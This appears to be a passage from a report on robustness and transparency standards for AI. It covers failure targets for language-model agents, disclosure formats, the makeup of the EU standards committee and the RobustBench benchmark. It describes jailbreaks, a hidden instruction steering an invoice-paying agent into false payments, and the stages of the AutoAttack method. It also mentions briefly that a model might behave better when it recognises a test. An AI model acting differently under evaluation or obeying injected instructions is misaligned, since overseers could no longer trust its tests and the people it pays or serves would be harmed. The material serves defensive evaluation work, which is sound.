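Engineers already set stricter targets for worse injuries, and they could do the same for larger losses. Scale is harder to deal with, because a service that handles a billion conversations a day would fail 1,000 times a day even at a failure rate of one in a million. A committee would have to decide whether to limit the risk to each user or the total harm. If it limited total harm, a popular model might need a stricter target than an unpopular one with the same behaviour.

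Language model failures also cluster more than failures from worn-out parts, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. A model might go a month without a failure and then fail thousands of times in an afternoon because someone posted a new jailbreak. The calculation of 3 million hours assumes a constant failure rate, but a language model's rate depends on what attackers have learned.

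The acceptable rate of the worst outcomes is too low to verify by counting them. Suppose people would tolerate one catastrophe in 1,000 years from a service with a billion conversations a day. That is one in 365 trillion conversations, and showing that a model meets this rate would take about 1,100 trillion test conversations without a catastrophe, or 3,000 years of normal traffic. The test conversations would also have to resemble those of the few people who want to cause a catastrophe. This is a good reason for the Code of Practice to set its limits by what a model is able to do. Without waiting for an epidemic, a company can test whether its model can explain how to make a pathogen.

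The argument for failure targets is much stronger when an agent has one job. Suppose a company uses a language model to pay invoices and wants fewer than one unapproved payment per million invoices. To show this by direct testing, the agent would have to process 3 million invoices without an unapproved payment. That would take far less time than driving a car for an equivalent test, but the company would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed, and a model that recognised the test might behave better than usual.

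An engineer would probably add a separate check, in the spirit of TR 5469. An ordinary program, with no learned parts, could compare each payment with a list of approved suppliers and their bank accounts. If the agent attempts a wrong payment on one invoice in 1,000, the program misses one wrong payment in 1,000, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, then a wrong payment gets through on only one invoice in a million. About 3,000 tests without a failure would support each one-in-1,000 figure.

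The target then applies to the payment system, and the model's developer would supply one of the figures that go into it. The car industry already treats general-purpose chips this way. The chipmaker states the conditions it assumed, and the carmaker checks that they hold in the car.

An attacker can make the multiplication unreliable. If a hidden instruction can make the agent attempt a false payment 80% of the time, the agent adds almost no protection, and the separate program has to stop nearly all the false payments. The company should therefore set the program's target as if the agent had already failed, and keep the list of bank accounts where the agent can't change it.

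## What do standards make developers disclose?

Most of the standards described so far let developers choose their own attacks, test conditions and pass marks. A buyer can interpret a test result only if the developer discloses those choices. The published standards on transparency mainly list what a developer could disclose. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to tell their customers how robust those systems are, but it doesn't specify how to express this.

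### Two models that are both "90% robust"

Suppose two companies offer a hospital an X-ray classifier, and both brochures say "90% robust". The companies ran very different tests, with these invented details:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to each pixel | 0.2% of the brightness range | 2% of the brightness range |
| What the attacker knows | Only the labels the model returns | Every parameter |
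| Attacks | One, prepared on a substitute model | Four, counted image by image |
| X-rays in the test | 50 | 1,000 |

Model B passed a much harder test. Model A might do just as well on that test or fail on almost every X-ray, and the hospital can't tell which from the brochure. Model A's figure is imprecise even for its own easy test, because 45 correct answers out of 50 give a 95% confidence interval of about 79% to 96%.

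The companies may also be measuring different things. "90% robust" could mean that the model reads 90% of all X-rays correctly under attack, or that it still reads correctly 90% of the X-rays it would get right without an attack. If the model normally reads 80% of X-rays correctly, the second meaning implies that it reads only 72% of all X-rays correctly under attack.

To compare the models, the hospital needs to know the measure, the threat model, the attacks, the test images, the version of the model and the date. A company that has run a proper test already has all of this, and it would fit on half a page.

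### Model cards and datasheets

The usual place for such details is a model card, a format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. According to Appel, the card has nine sections, including the model's intended use, training data and results. Developers are supposed to break the results down by group or condition. In a good card for the pneumonia model trained in Guangzhou, the developers would state that the training X-rays came from children there and give separate accuracy figures for other hospitals. A hospital in Qatar would then know to run its own test first.

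Datasheets for datasets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues published in 2021, do a similar job for data. Dataset creators answer questions about why and how the data was collected, how it was processed, who maintains it and whether old versions remain available. Access to old versions would help a company check whether an attacker had altered its copy.

Both formats came from researchers, not standards bodies, and neither has a section on security. The closest is the model card's section on ethical considerations, where developers describe risks and harms. A developer could fill in all nine sections of a model card and report "90% robust" without stating a threat model.

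Many developers leave parts of their model cards blank. The low completion rates given earlier come from a 2024 study of 32,111 cards, which used data from 2022, so practice may have changed. Developers in that study filled in the training section far more often than the section on risks and limitations. Appel attributes the gaps partly to the effort involved, especially when the writer isn't an expert in machine learning.

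### A proposal to add security

Appel's own proposal, from 2025, is to add a security section with five fields to the model card. The entries on the right are invented:

| Field | What the maker of the X-ray classifier might write |
|---|---|
| Risk analysis | 12 hospitals and 300 staff can query the model; it learned from patient data |
| Training and evaluation data | Two public collections; we removed suspicious images; no adversarial training |
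| Model security | We inspected the model for backdoors and added a watermark to identify copies |
| Stealing and inference attacks | Users must log in and can send 500 queries a day |
| Security testing | An outside team attacked the model in March; results attached |

Appel also adds four questions to the datasheet. Does the data's purpose make an attack more likely? Did its creators guard against attacks when they processed it? Has anyone successfully attacked it? Will it get security updates? Answers to the last two would have helped the company that trained its classifier on a poisoned collection, if the publisher had discovered and recorded the tampering.

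Appel reviewed research published since 2019 on machine-learning security and on the documentation of models and ordinary software to build the proposal. Nobody has yet tested whether the new fields make models more secure. Appel suggests an experiment in which an organisation requires some of its staff to complete the forms, then attacks the systems built by staff with and without this requirement and compares how often the attacks succeed. The organisation would need to choose the staff at random, since teams that volunteer for extra paperwork may already be more careful.

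The fields are a sensible checklist, but they don't solve the hospital's problem. In the testing field, developers report whether anyone tested the model's security and what they found, but they aren't asked for the threat model, so the maker of model A could write "90% robust" there too.

### Levels and lists

IEEE 7001, the IEEE's 2022 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets levels that an assessor can check. A system gets a separate level, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for each of five groups: users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users such as radiologists, a manual with example situations is enough for level 1. Level 3 requires the system to explain on request what it has just done, and level 4 requires it to explain what it would do in a situation the user describes.

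An assessor can answer yes or no at each level, which is rare in this field. But it's much easier to check that a system gives explanations than that the explanations are right. The levels for users also concern the system's behaviour, not its test results, so a classifier could reach level 4 for radiologists while its maker disclosed nothing about attacks.

ISO/IEC 12792, which ISO (2025) published in November 2025, is a taxonomy, or sorted list, of the information that people might need about an AI system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) is the same text, adopted unchanged as a European Standard. It sorts the information into four levels:

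- **Context:** effects on workers, consumers and the environment.
- **System:** purpose, limitations, uses to avoid, and quality and performance.
- **Model:** the type of technology, how the developer built it and the hardware it needs.
- **Dataset:** where the data came from, its properties, and its biases.

The standard also discusses what information different readers need. For example, a customer wants to know whether a system suits its situation, while an auditor wants to know whether the system meets its requirements. The list is modular, so a company that builds its classifier on a public pre-trained network can refer to that network's documentation and write only the new parts.

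A shared list makes it easier to notice what a developer has left out. But none of the standard's headings covers robustness or security, so a company would probably report attack tests under quality and performance. The standard also accepts that some disclosures, such as proprietary source code, are inappropriate. It lets an organisation weigh the costs and benefits of disclosing each item, even though a bad result would often embarrass that same organisation.

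### What Article 13 adds

Article 13 of the AI Act requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers, the organisations that use it, can interpret its output. The provider must also supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The Spanish agency AESIA (2025) reprints the article in its guide to transparency.

The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect. They must describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change those levels, which for the X-ray classifier should include unfamiliar scanners. Where appropriate, the instructions must cover how well the system works for particular groups of people, such as children.

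This is the strongest disclosure rule for robustness in any of these documents, but it leaves a gap. Article 13 mentions metrics only in connection with accuracy, so the maker of model A might argue that "90% robust" is a level of robustness and that it need not say more. The hospital could reply that a score is incomplete without its test conditions, and cite recital 72 (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which says deployers should be able to evaluate a system's functionality and understand its strengths and limitations. The hospital has the better argument, but a one-sentence requirement in a standard could settle the matter.

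That standard should be prEN 18229-2. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from the German electrical engineering association, still called it a draft on 3 November 2026. According to VDE, it defines terms, requirements and guidelines for transparency over a system's life.

Transparency has moved between parts of the series. In February 2026, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that it was in Part 1, together with logging and human oversight, and that the working group had sent its final version to the European Commission. In March, the Serbian standards institute (ISS) registered Part 3, *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), under the title "Transparency and human oversight". By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed transparency separately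 as Part 2.

The transparency draft hasn't gone to public enquiry, and the committee keeps its working drafts confidential, so outsiders can't yet read what providers will have to disclose. DIN expects a draft in January 2027. If the enquiry opens then and the standard moves as fast as the one on quality management, the Commission could cite it in about January 2028, a month after providers of recruitment and credit-scoring systems must comply.

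CEN's draft on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, requires the provider to answer questions about each hazardous situation, such as whether the harm would be irreversible, and the answers determine which extra requirements apply. The transparency standard could borrow this approach and require providers to disclose full test conditions wherever a wrong model output could cause irreversible harm, as a missed case of pneumonia could.

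In August 2026, Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena and colleagues published *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems*. It is a DIN SPEC, a German specification that is quicker to produce than a full standard. Following it gives developers no presumption of conformity with the Act.

### What companies disclose now

The best measurements cover makers of general-purpose AI models, also called foundation models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company names its main sources of training data. Seven companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

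| Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that those two disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

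The overall average was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Some of the fall may be because the researchers rewrote many of the index's indicators and added companies. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computation and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Most companies publish evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found that they often reveal too little about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model can score well because it has already seen the questions, so the published scores are hard to trust without this information.

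In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models. Business customers may be asking harder questions, which would be encouraging for hospitals, but four companies are too few to show this. Companies that wrote their own reports also scored higher, so the index partly measures how much effort companies put into taking part.

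A company can earn points by openly reporting bad results, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is robust. The index also covers models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, which their makers have since replaced.

### Attackers, rivals and who gets to see what

Appel acknowledges that a public security section could help attackers. Mishcon de Reya's *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability*, a law firm's guide to the UK's AI principles, likewise advises developers to consider whether some forms of transparency make security worse. The danger depends on the detail:

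- **A limit on queries** gives away little. Raj and colleagues needed 5,000 queries to copy the gallbladder classifier, so a limit of 500 a day means ten days' work for an attacker with one account. But an attacker could discover the limit just by reaching it.
- **The source of the training data** is more useful, because an attacker could tamper with it before the company next trains the model.
- **The exact design of an input filter** lets an attacker build a copy and practise on it.
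- **Images that fool the model** are useful immediately, and the company may need months to retrain it.

Developers should disclose the threat model and the score along with the query limit. Knowing that a model withstood changes of up to 2% on 90% of X-rays doesn't tell an attacker how to fool it on the rest. Carlini and colleagues' rule is that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy. Keeping a weak defence secret can still give developers time to fix it.

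Many companies worry more about rivals, who could copy training data and methods that are expensive to develop. Test conditions are worth much less to a rival, but a company that discloses them can still lose sales. Suppose model B's maker reports 70% under a hard test, while model A's maker advertises 90% and doesn't mention how easy its test was. A hospital in a hurry may choose model A. No company wants to be the first to publish a lower number, so a rule that binds all of them would work better than a voluntary form.

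Developers can avoid most of these dangers by giving different people different amounts of detail. For the X-ray classifier, the division might look like this:

| | Public | Hospital | Assessor or authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robustness tests** | Score, threat model, attacks, version and date | Results for each scanner and patient group | Code and images to repeat the test |
| **Known weaknesses** | General description | How to work around them | The inputs that cause failures |
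| **Training data** | Kind of data and countries | Names of the collections | Access to the data |
| **Defences** | Which types it has | Settings the hospital must maintain | Full design |

The AI Act already works partly this way. Deployers get the instructions for use, while authorities and outside assessors can see the more detailed technical documentation. The Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires most providers of systems for its listed uses, such as recruitment, to put their instructions for use in a public database. Attackers and rivals will therefore often see what these providers tell customers about robustness. A detail that a company sends to 2,000 hospitals won't stay secret for long even without a database.

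Restricting the details also excludes the people best at finding bad tests. Independent researchers, not regulators, broke the published defences described earlier, and they often needed the code and the trained model to do it. If only an authority can see these, it must employ people with the same skills or give outside researchers access under a confidentiality agreement.

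## Who writes the standards, and who is missing?

CEN and CENELEC don't say who sits on JTC 21, the committee deciding what AI companies must disclose, or who employs its members, even though the members' choices about which attacks to cover and where to set pass marks can acquire legal force.

### How to get a seat and a vote

Suppose an engineer at the company that makes the X-ray classifier wants to influence the robustness standard. The company joins a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany, usually for a fee. The engineer then joins that body's AI committee, called a mirror committee because it follows JTC 21's work. The national body can appoint the engineer to one of JTC 21's working groups, which draft the standards.

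Experts in a working group speak for themselves and their employers, and the group works by consensus. Only countries vote, and they do so above the working-group level. Each country's mirror committee agrees on a position that its delegation must follow at JTC 21's plenary meetings. The national bodies later vote on the finished draft, and larger countries' votes count for more.

ISO and IEC have a similar system, except that each country has one vote. A draft International Standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all the votes cast are against.

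EU law also gives a place to organisations that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. These "Annex III organisations" can attend JTC 21 and comment on drafts but can't vote, and ISO and IEC don't automatically admit them. The European Commission gives them yearly grants that average €1.65 million for small firms, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for the environment and €366,000 for workers. The grants must cover their work on all standards, not just AI.

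For most participants, the time required is probably a greater burden than the fee. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, reports that about 200 people registered for JTC 21's four-day meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025. Someone who attended two such meetings a year, plus a two-hour online meeting every week, would spend about 160 hours in meetings, or a month of full-time work, not counting time spent reading drafts. Experts typically pay for their own travel and hotels.

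### What stays confidential

Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should stay within the participating bodies. Participants receive the minutes and a list of members, but the public doesn't. In the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials defended keeping the minutes private on grounds of copyright and data protection.

The list of members names the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. When a campaign group asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, officials replied that they had no document containing them.

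The code of conduct also tells participants who use information from a meeting that isn't in the official minutes to reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" unless those participants consent. Critics often quote only those words and leave out both limits.

The public can see the work programme and, once a draft reaches public enquiry, can comment on it through a national body. CEN-CENELEC told the Ombudsman that it had done more than usual to inform people about the AI standards, for example through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

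Finished standards normally cost money. In March 2024 the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards (Euronews, 2024) and overturned the Commission's refusal to release some of them. The Commission interprets the ruling as covering a standard only after the Official Journal cites it. On that reading, the public now has a right of access to EN 18286, the quality-management standard, but not to the robustness draft or the arguments behind it.

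### Counting the members

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to work out the membership for itself. For Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21. They added others whom colleagues had named in posts, and a few from sources such as conference profiles. They found 143 people:

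| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Companies and consultancies together made up 55%. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms, including four at Microsoft. Another four worked for the Chinese firm Huawei.

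The researchers acknowledge that the list is incomplete and that they couldn't confirm every name. The Commission had told them more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the list is missing 57 people, and the true share of companies and consultancies could be anywhere between 39% and 68%. The method may also overcount consultants, who have a commercial reason to advertise their membership that civil servants don't, though the researchers see no reason to expect bias in who mentions the committee online.

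The Commission cites a questionnaire, sent out by a JTC 21 task group in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Yet the Commission had earlier told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. The questionnaire's results are on the committee's internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many people answered.

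Both figures could be right. If consultants count as independent, 62% of members in Corporate Europe Observatory's count did not work directly for a company selling its own products or services. The disagreement may therefore be mostly about consultants, who don't have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent. Publishing the names of their clients would help settle it.

### Influence beyond the headcount

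A large company can take part in several countries at once by joining the national body wherever it has an office, and it may hire consultants elsewhere. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory anonymously that people from seven countries had supported the same view and turned out to have the same manager. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled experts from different countries defending each other's comments while working for the same company.

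The few mirror committees that publish their members have a similar balance. Industry held more than half the places in the French, British and Dutch committees. Civil society held 4% of the places in the French committee and two of the 89 in the British one. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. These employees can't depart from the national position once it is agreed, but they can influence it beforehand.

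International committees matter too, because JTC 21 often starts from their texts. Corporate Europe Observatory found that the vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, which wrote the neural-network robustness series. One expert active in both committees said SC 42's documents often contain recommendations instead of requirements because requirements cost companies money.

That may partly explain why so many standards let developers choose which attacks to test against and what the pass marks are. But the difficulty of measuring robustness explains it at least as well, and would remain even if no companies took part. "Industry" also includes firms with opposing interests. The German company DEKRA, which has people on JTC 21, tests and certifies products, so stricter tests could bring it more work.

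### The Ombudsman's inquiry

On 16 July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It suggested rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission.

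Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, contains 13 questions and requests for documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their employers. The Commission had said it was not responsible for what standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho found this hard to reconcile with court rulings that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

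The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 that it monitors the work and will check each standard before citing it, but is not allowed to interfere with technical content that meets the law. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on JTC 21, but they could not vote or take part in the drafting. The Commission rejected applying the rules for expert groups because they require members to have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that make AI systems.

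That is a good reason not to copy those rules in full, but it doesn't justify keeping experts' employers secret, since publishing them wouldn't exclude anyone. The Commission also said someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect CEN-CENELEC's business model. This concern is plausible for drafts, because the national bodies sell standards, but much less so for a list of employers.

In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho wrote on 30 April that important issues remained. The court had ruled on finished standards but not on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make standards bodies more open.

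Anjinho decided the case on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to increase civil society's participation. She encouraged it to use the means it has to get standards bodies to make their procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so. The decision is milder than the headline under which the European Ombudsman announced it two days later, which was about asking the Commission to enhance transparency.

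The Commission doesn't have to follow these suggestions, so the experts' employers may stay secret. But its request for the AI standards already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have involved different groups, and a future request could ask them to publish the experts' affiliations. If they refused that request, they would lose the work.

### What the Commission checks

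The Commission's review is the main safeguard against a committee writing rules to suit its members. In February 2025 about a dozen officials examined all the AI drafts and found problems, including requirements at the wrong level of detail. The final review will use the same checklist. Two of its criteria matter especially for robustness: a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible.

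The first criterion should count against Principle 3 of the cybersecurity draft, which does not define its exception for techniques that are "not reasonably attainable". The second could do harm if officials apply it too strictly, because it favours a fixed set of attacks over a skilled team, which would usually find more failures.

### Are there enough specialists in attacks?

Neither CEN nor CENELEC publishes how many JTC 21 members have experience attacking or defending models. The task group's questionnaire asked about nationality, gender and the interests people represent, but the Commission doesn't mention technical specialism. Any shortage of such experience has to be inferred from other evidence.

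An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people followed the work in practice and at most five wrote the standards. A group that small can easily include nobody who has broken a published defence. That looks like the case for the ISO/IEC draft on statistical methods, which has two sentences on attacks. But the European cybersecurity draft covers attacks in much more detail, so its authors evidently include people who know the subject. The observer from the Commission's cybersecurity unit is one of the two Commission observers who take a less active part.

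Researchers have good reasons to stay out of standards work. Someone who breaks a well-known defence can publish the result within months and cite it in a job application. A standard takes years and doesn't name its authors, and the discussions behind it are confidential. CEN-CENELEC's copyright policy also lets contributors keep using their own material only if this doesn't harm the exploitation of the standard, which may worry a researcher who wants to publish a test method.

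The EU has tried to improve these incentives. In 2023 the Commission recommended that universities recognise work on standards when they assess researchers, and StandICT.eu has offered grants to European experts who take part. Both measures suggest officials saw a problem, but they concern standards in general, so neither is evidence about specialists in attacks. It would take a survey to show whether money, careers or lack of interest keeps those specialists away.

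The career problem largely disappears if a company pays for an expert's time, so the specialists most able to attend standards meetings are likely to work for large companies whose models the standard will cover. They may give excellent advice on how to run an attack and still prefer a low pass mark.

### Engineering decisions and decisions about rights

Companies have a strong claim to take part in drafting because they know how models behave in real products and have to carry out the tests. Without them, a committee might require full access to a model's parameters, which a company that rents the model doesn't have, or a test that takes longer than the product stays on sale.

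Critics such as Natalia Giorgi of ETUC argue that private organisations should not decide questions of fundamental rights, though Giorgi accepts that standards are useful for technical detail. Earlier harmonised standards mostly dealt with the safety of products such as toys and medical devices, whereas the AI Act also covers systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

Robustness involves both kinds of decision. How to search for the worst permitted change to an X-ray is an engineering question, and a vote among patients wouldn't help answer it. Whether a hospital may use a model that fails on 30% of X-rays under attack is not just an engineering question, because patients bear the harm while the developer would have to pay to reduce it. For a recruitment system, the committee might also have to decide whether a good average score can make up for frequent failures on CVs from people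 writing in a second language.

Writing the test method and setting the pass mark need different people. Specialists in attacks could write the test method, with companies checking that it is practical. Hospitals, patients and regulators should then have a real say in the pass mark for medical systems, and workers' and equality groups should have one in the pass mark for recruitment systems. Adding more civil-society members to a working group on attack methods would do less good, since few of them could judge whether an attack was strong enough.

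### A new standardisation law

Regulation 1025/2012 governs this system and sets out the roles of the Commission, the standards bodies and the Annex III organisations. In late 2025 the Commission consulted on revising it, and ECOS (2025), the environmental coalition among the Annex III organisations, responded. The Commission proposed a replacement in October 2026.

Companies and campaigners want different things from reform. In *Assessing merits and bottlenecks in Europe's standardisation system* (2024), DIGITALEUROPE, a technology industry association with members on JTC 21, considers the regulation sound and attributes the problems to how officials apply it. It wants the Commission to cite standards faster and to judge them against the original request, without adding subjective criteria. The Commission's evaluation, published in June 2025, found that the Annex III organisations struggled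 with long procedures, the cost of taking part and the way standards bodies are run.

Shorter procedures would help both sides, because a small organisation can't follow a draft for five years. But they can also reduce access. If national bodies have two months instead of four to comment, a company with full-time standards staff will manage, while a patients' group that meets once a quarter may miss the deadline. The measures CEN and CENELEC adopted to deal with the delay to the AI standards, which include giving late drafts to a small group of existing members, carry the same risk.

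The most useful changes for access would be a public register of experts and their employers, and money to pay independent specialists. Giving the Annex III organisations a vote would be a bigger step, because a 2022 amendment reserved the main decisions on requested standards for national bodies. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the new law, and reaching agreement often takes more than a year, so JTC 21 will probably write most of the robustness standard under the present rules.

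## How could standards change what researchers do?

Researchers who study attacks have already adopted a common test without a standards body setting one. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that university researchers started in 2020, ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy under fixed rules. It is the closest thing to an experiment on how a shared standard affects research.

### How RobustBench works

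The best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the same threat model for every entry. The attacker knows the whole model and may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, or about 3%.

Each model then faces AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed to run without any tuning. Each of its four attacks runs only on the photographs that the earlier ones failed to turn into adversarial examples:

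1. **A self-adjusting gradient attack.** It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point found so far.
2. **The same search with another measure of error.** The usual measure goes flat when a model is extremely confident, which leaves no gradient to follow. This one compares the model's scores with one another, so it still works.
3. **A search for the smallest change** that produces a wrong answer.
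4. **A black-box attack.** It ignores gradients, tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per photograph.

Using a mixture of attacks matters because a defence can stop one kind and not another. One model that Croce and Hein tested had 89.5% accuracy against the first attack and 0% against the second.

Two laboratories that run AutoAttack on the same model should get nearly the same score, which isn't true of attacks that experts design by hand. RobustBench's maintainers achieve this partly by excluding models that give attackers no gradient, behave randomly or run their own search before answering, because no fixed set of attacks tests these reliably. They also rerun the test themselves, flag results that look too good, and publish any lower score that an outsider's attack produces. A regulator who copied these rules would have to tell some companies that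 nobody could yet certify their defence, even if it was good.

### The record since 2020

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 16 points since AutoAttack appeared:

| Date | Best robust accuracy | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | 59.53% | Extra photographs from outside CIFAR-10 |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | Extra photographs and a large network |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | Better ways of varying the training images |
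| 2023 | 70.69% | Tens of millions of artificial images |
| 2023 | 71.07% | A modified network design |
| April 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million artificial images |
| June 2024 | 75.28% | A step added after training |

Most of the gains came from more data and computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the April 2024 record on CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 training images, by training on pictures from an image generator (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). The training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

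The June 2024 record needed no new training. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) took a model that had already had adversarial training, measured the average of each group of values inside it, and made the model replace any value close to its group's average with that average. This removes many of the small variations that attackers exploit but keeps larger ones, and barely affects ordinary accuracy. The score is still only an upper bound, and perhaps a less certain one than usual, because the added step passes back no gradient for the values it replaces.

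That model still led the field in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), whose July 2026 list of 98 RobustBench models for this test contains none from 2025 or 2026. *Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 survey, still treats the 300-million-image model as the best. Progress on this test seems to have stopped, or researchers have stopped submitting models to it.

The amount of computation required is one likely reason. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90%, and getting close to that would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many as their own record took. Running that many operations would take 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024 around 3,000 years.

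People who were shown some of the attacked photographs labelled about 90% of them correctly. The rest had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted. RobustBench's threat model assumes that a 3% change never alters what a picture shows, so the test marks some reasonable answers as wrong. The human study was small, but it suggests that even a model that recognises pictures as well as a person does could not get a perfect score.

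As robustness improved, accuracy on unaltered photographs also rose, from 89.7% for the March 2020 leader to 93.6% for the June 2024 leader. But the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%, so the most robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on such photographs.

RobustBench may have made reported scores more accurate. It is less clear that it raised them, because it didn't supply the extra data or the computers, and scores might have risen without it. When Croce and Hein first ran AutoAttack, 13 of 49 models scored more than ten points below their developers' figures, including eight that scored more than 30 points below. By March 2021, the developers of the top three models on RobustBench had run AutoAttack and a further attack before publishing, and their results were within 0.1 points of the maintainers'. The top three are a favourable sample, since a model with an inflated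 score would have fallen down the ranking, but the change is still large.

### What the test leaves out

The drawback of a common test is that researchers may work on whatever it measures. RobustBench's main rankings measure how well models withstand small pixel changes, which few real attackers seem to use. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's detector could not classify confidently. Most were unlike the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, the attackers had used tricks that security experts had known for decades.

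An anti-phishing contest in 2021 had similar results. The first- and third-place teams relied on their knowledge of phishing and needed only 320 and 608 queries to get past the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't yet prove the claim in their title. An incident database would also miss attacks that nobody noticed.

Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 78 considered only deep learning, and only three gave any cost in dollars. The RobustBench leaderboard probably reinforced this pattern, but it can't have caused most of it. Researchers had already written more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples when it began, and its founders chose small pixel changes because they were the most studied.

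Some researchers had warned about the habit earlier. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a talk on the field's future, described the pixel test as a "toy game" that was useful for basic research because its rules were clear and it was hard to win. The talk also called for a practical way to measure performance in more realistic situations.

Croce and colleagues agree that withstanding small changes is necessary but not sufficient, but they point out that models that withstand them have other uses, such as making a network's decisions easier to interpret. They also run a separate ranking for blur, noise and other accidental damage to images, which is closer to the problems a hospital would have with an old scanner.

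### What a formal standard could add

A formal standard could give researchers a shared threat model for a particular use. RobustBench has done this for photographs, which is good evidence that it makes results comparable. A committee for medical imaging could do the same with changes that matter in hospitals, such as a new scanner or an altered image file. It could also adopt the rule in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that anyone who studies a set of attack rules for security reasons should give at least one realistic example of where they apply. Researchers would then find it harder to choose a threat model merely because it is convenient.

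Legal requirements might also create funding and jobs for people who measure robustness. If companies need a test result to sell a product, they will pay for it, and universities will have a reason to train testers. There is no direct evidence of this for robustness yet. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet, and Nolte and colleagues find the Act's wording too vague for researchers to know what they need to develop.

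Encryption is a partial precedent. US federal agencies must use validated encryption modules, and this requirement supports an industry of accredited testing laboratories. But the industry's existence doesn't show that the requirement leads to funding for research into better tests, and a company that only needs a certificate may prefer the cheapest laboratory.

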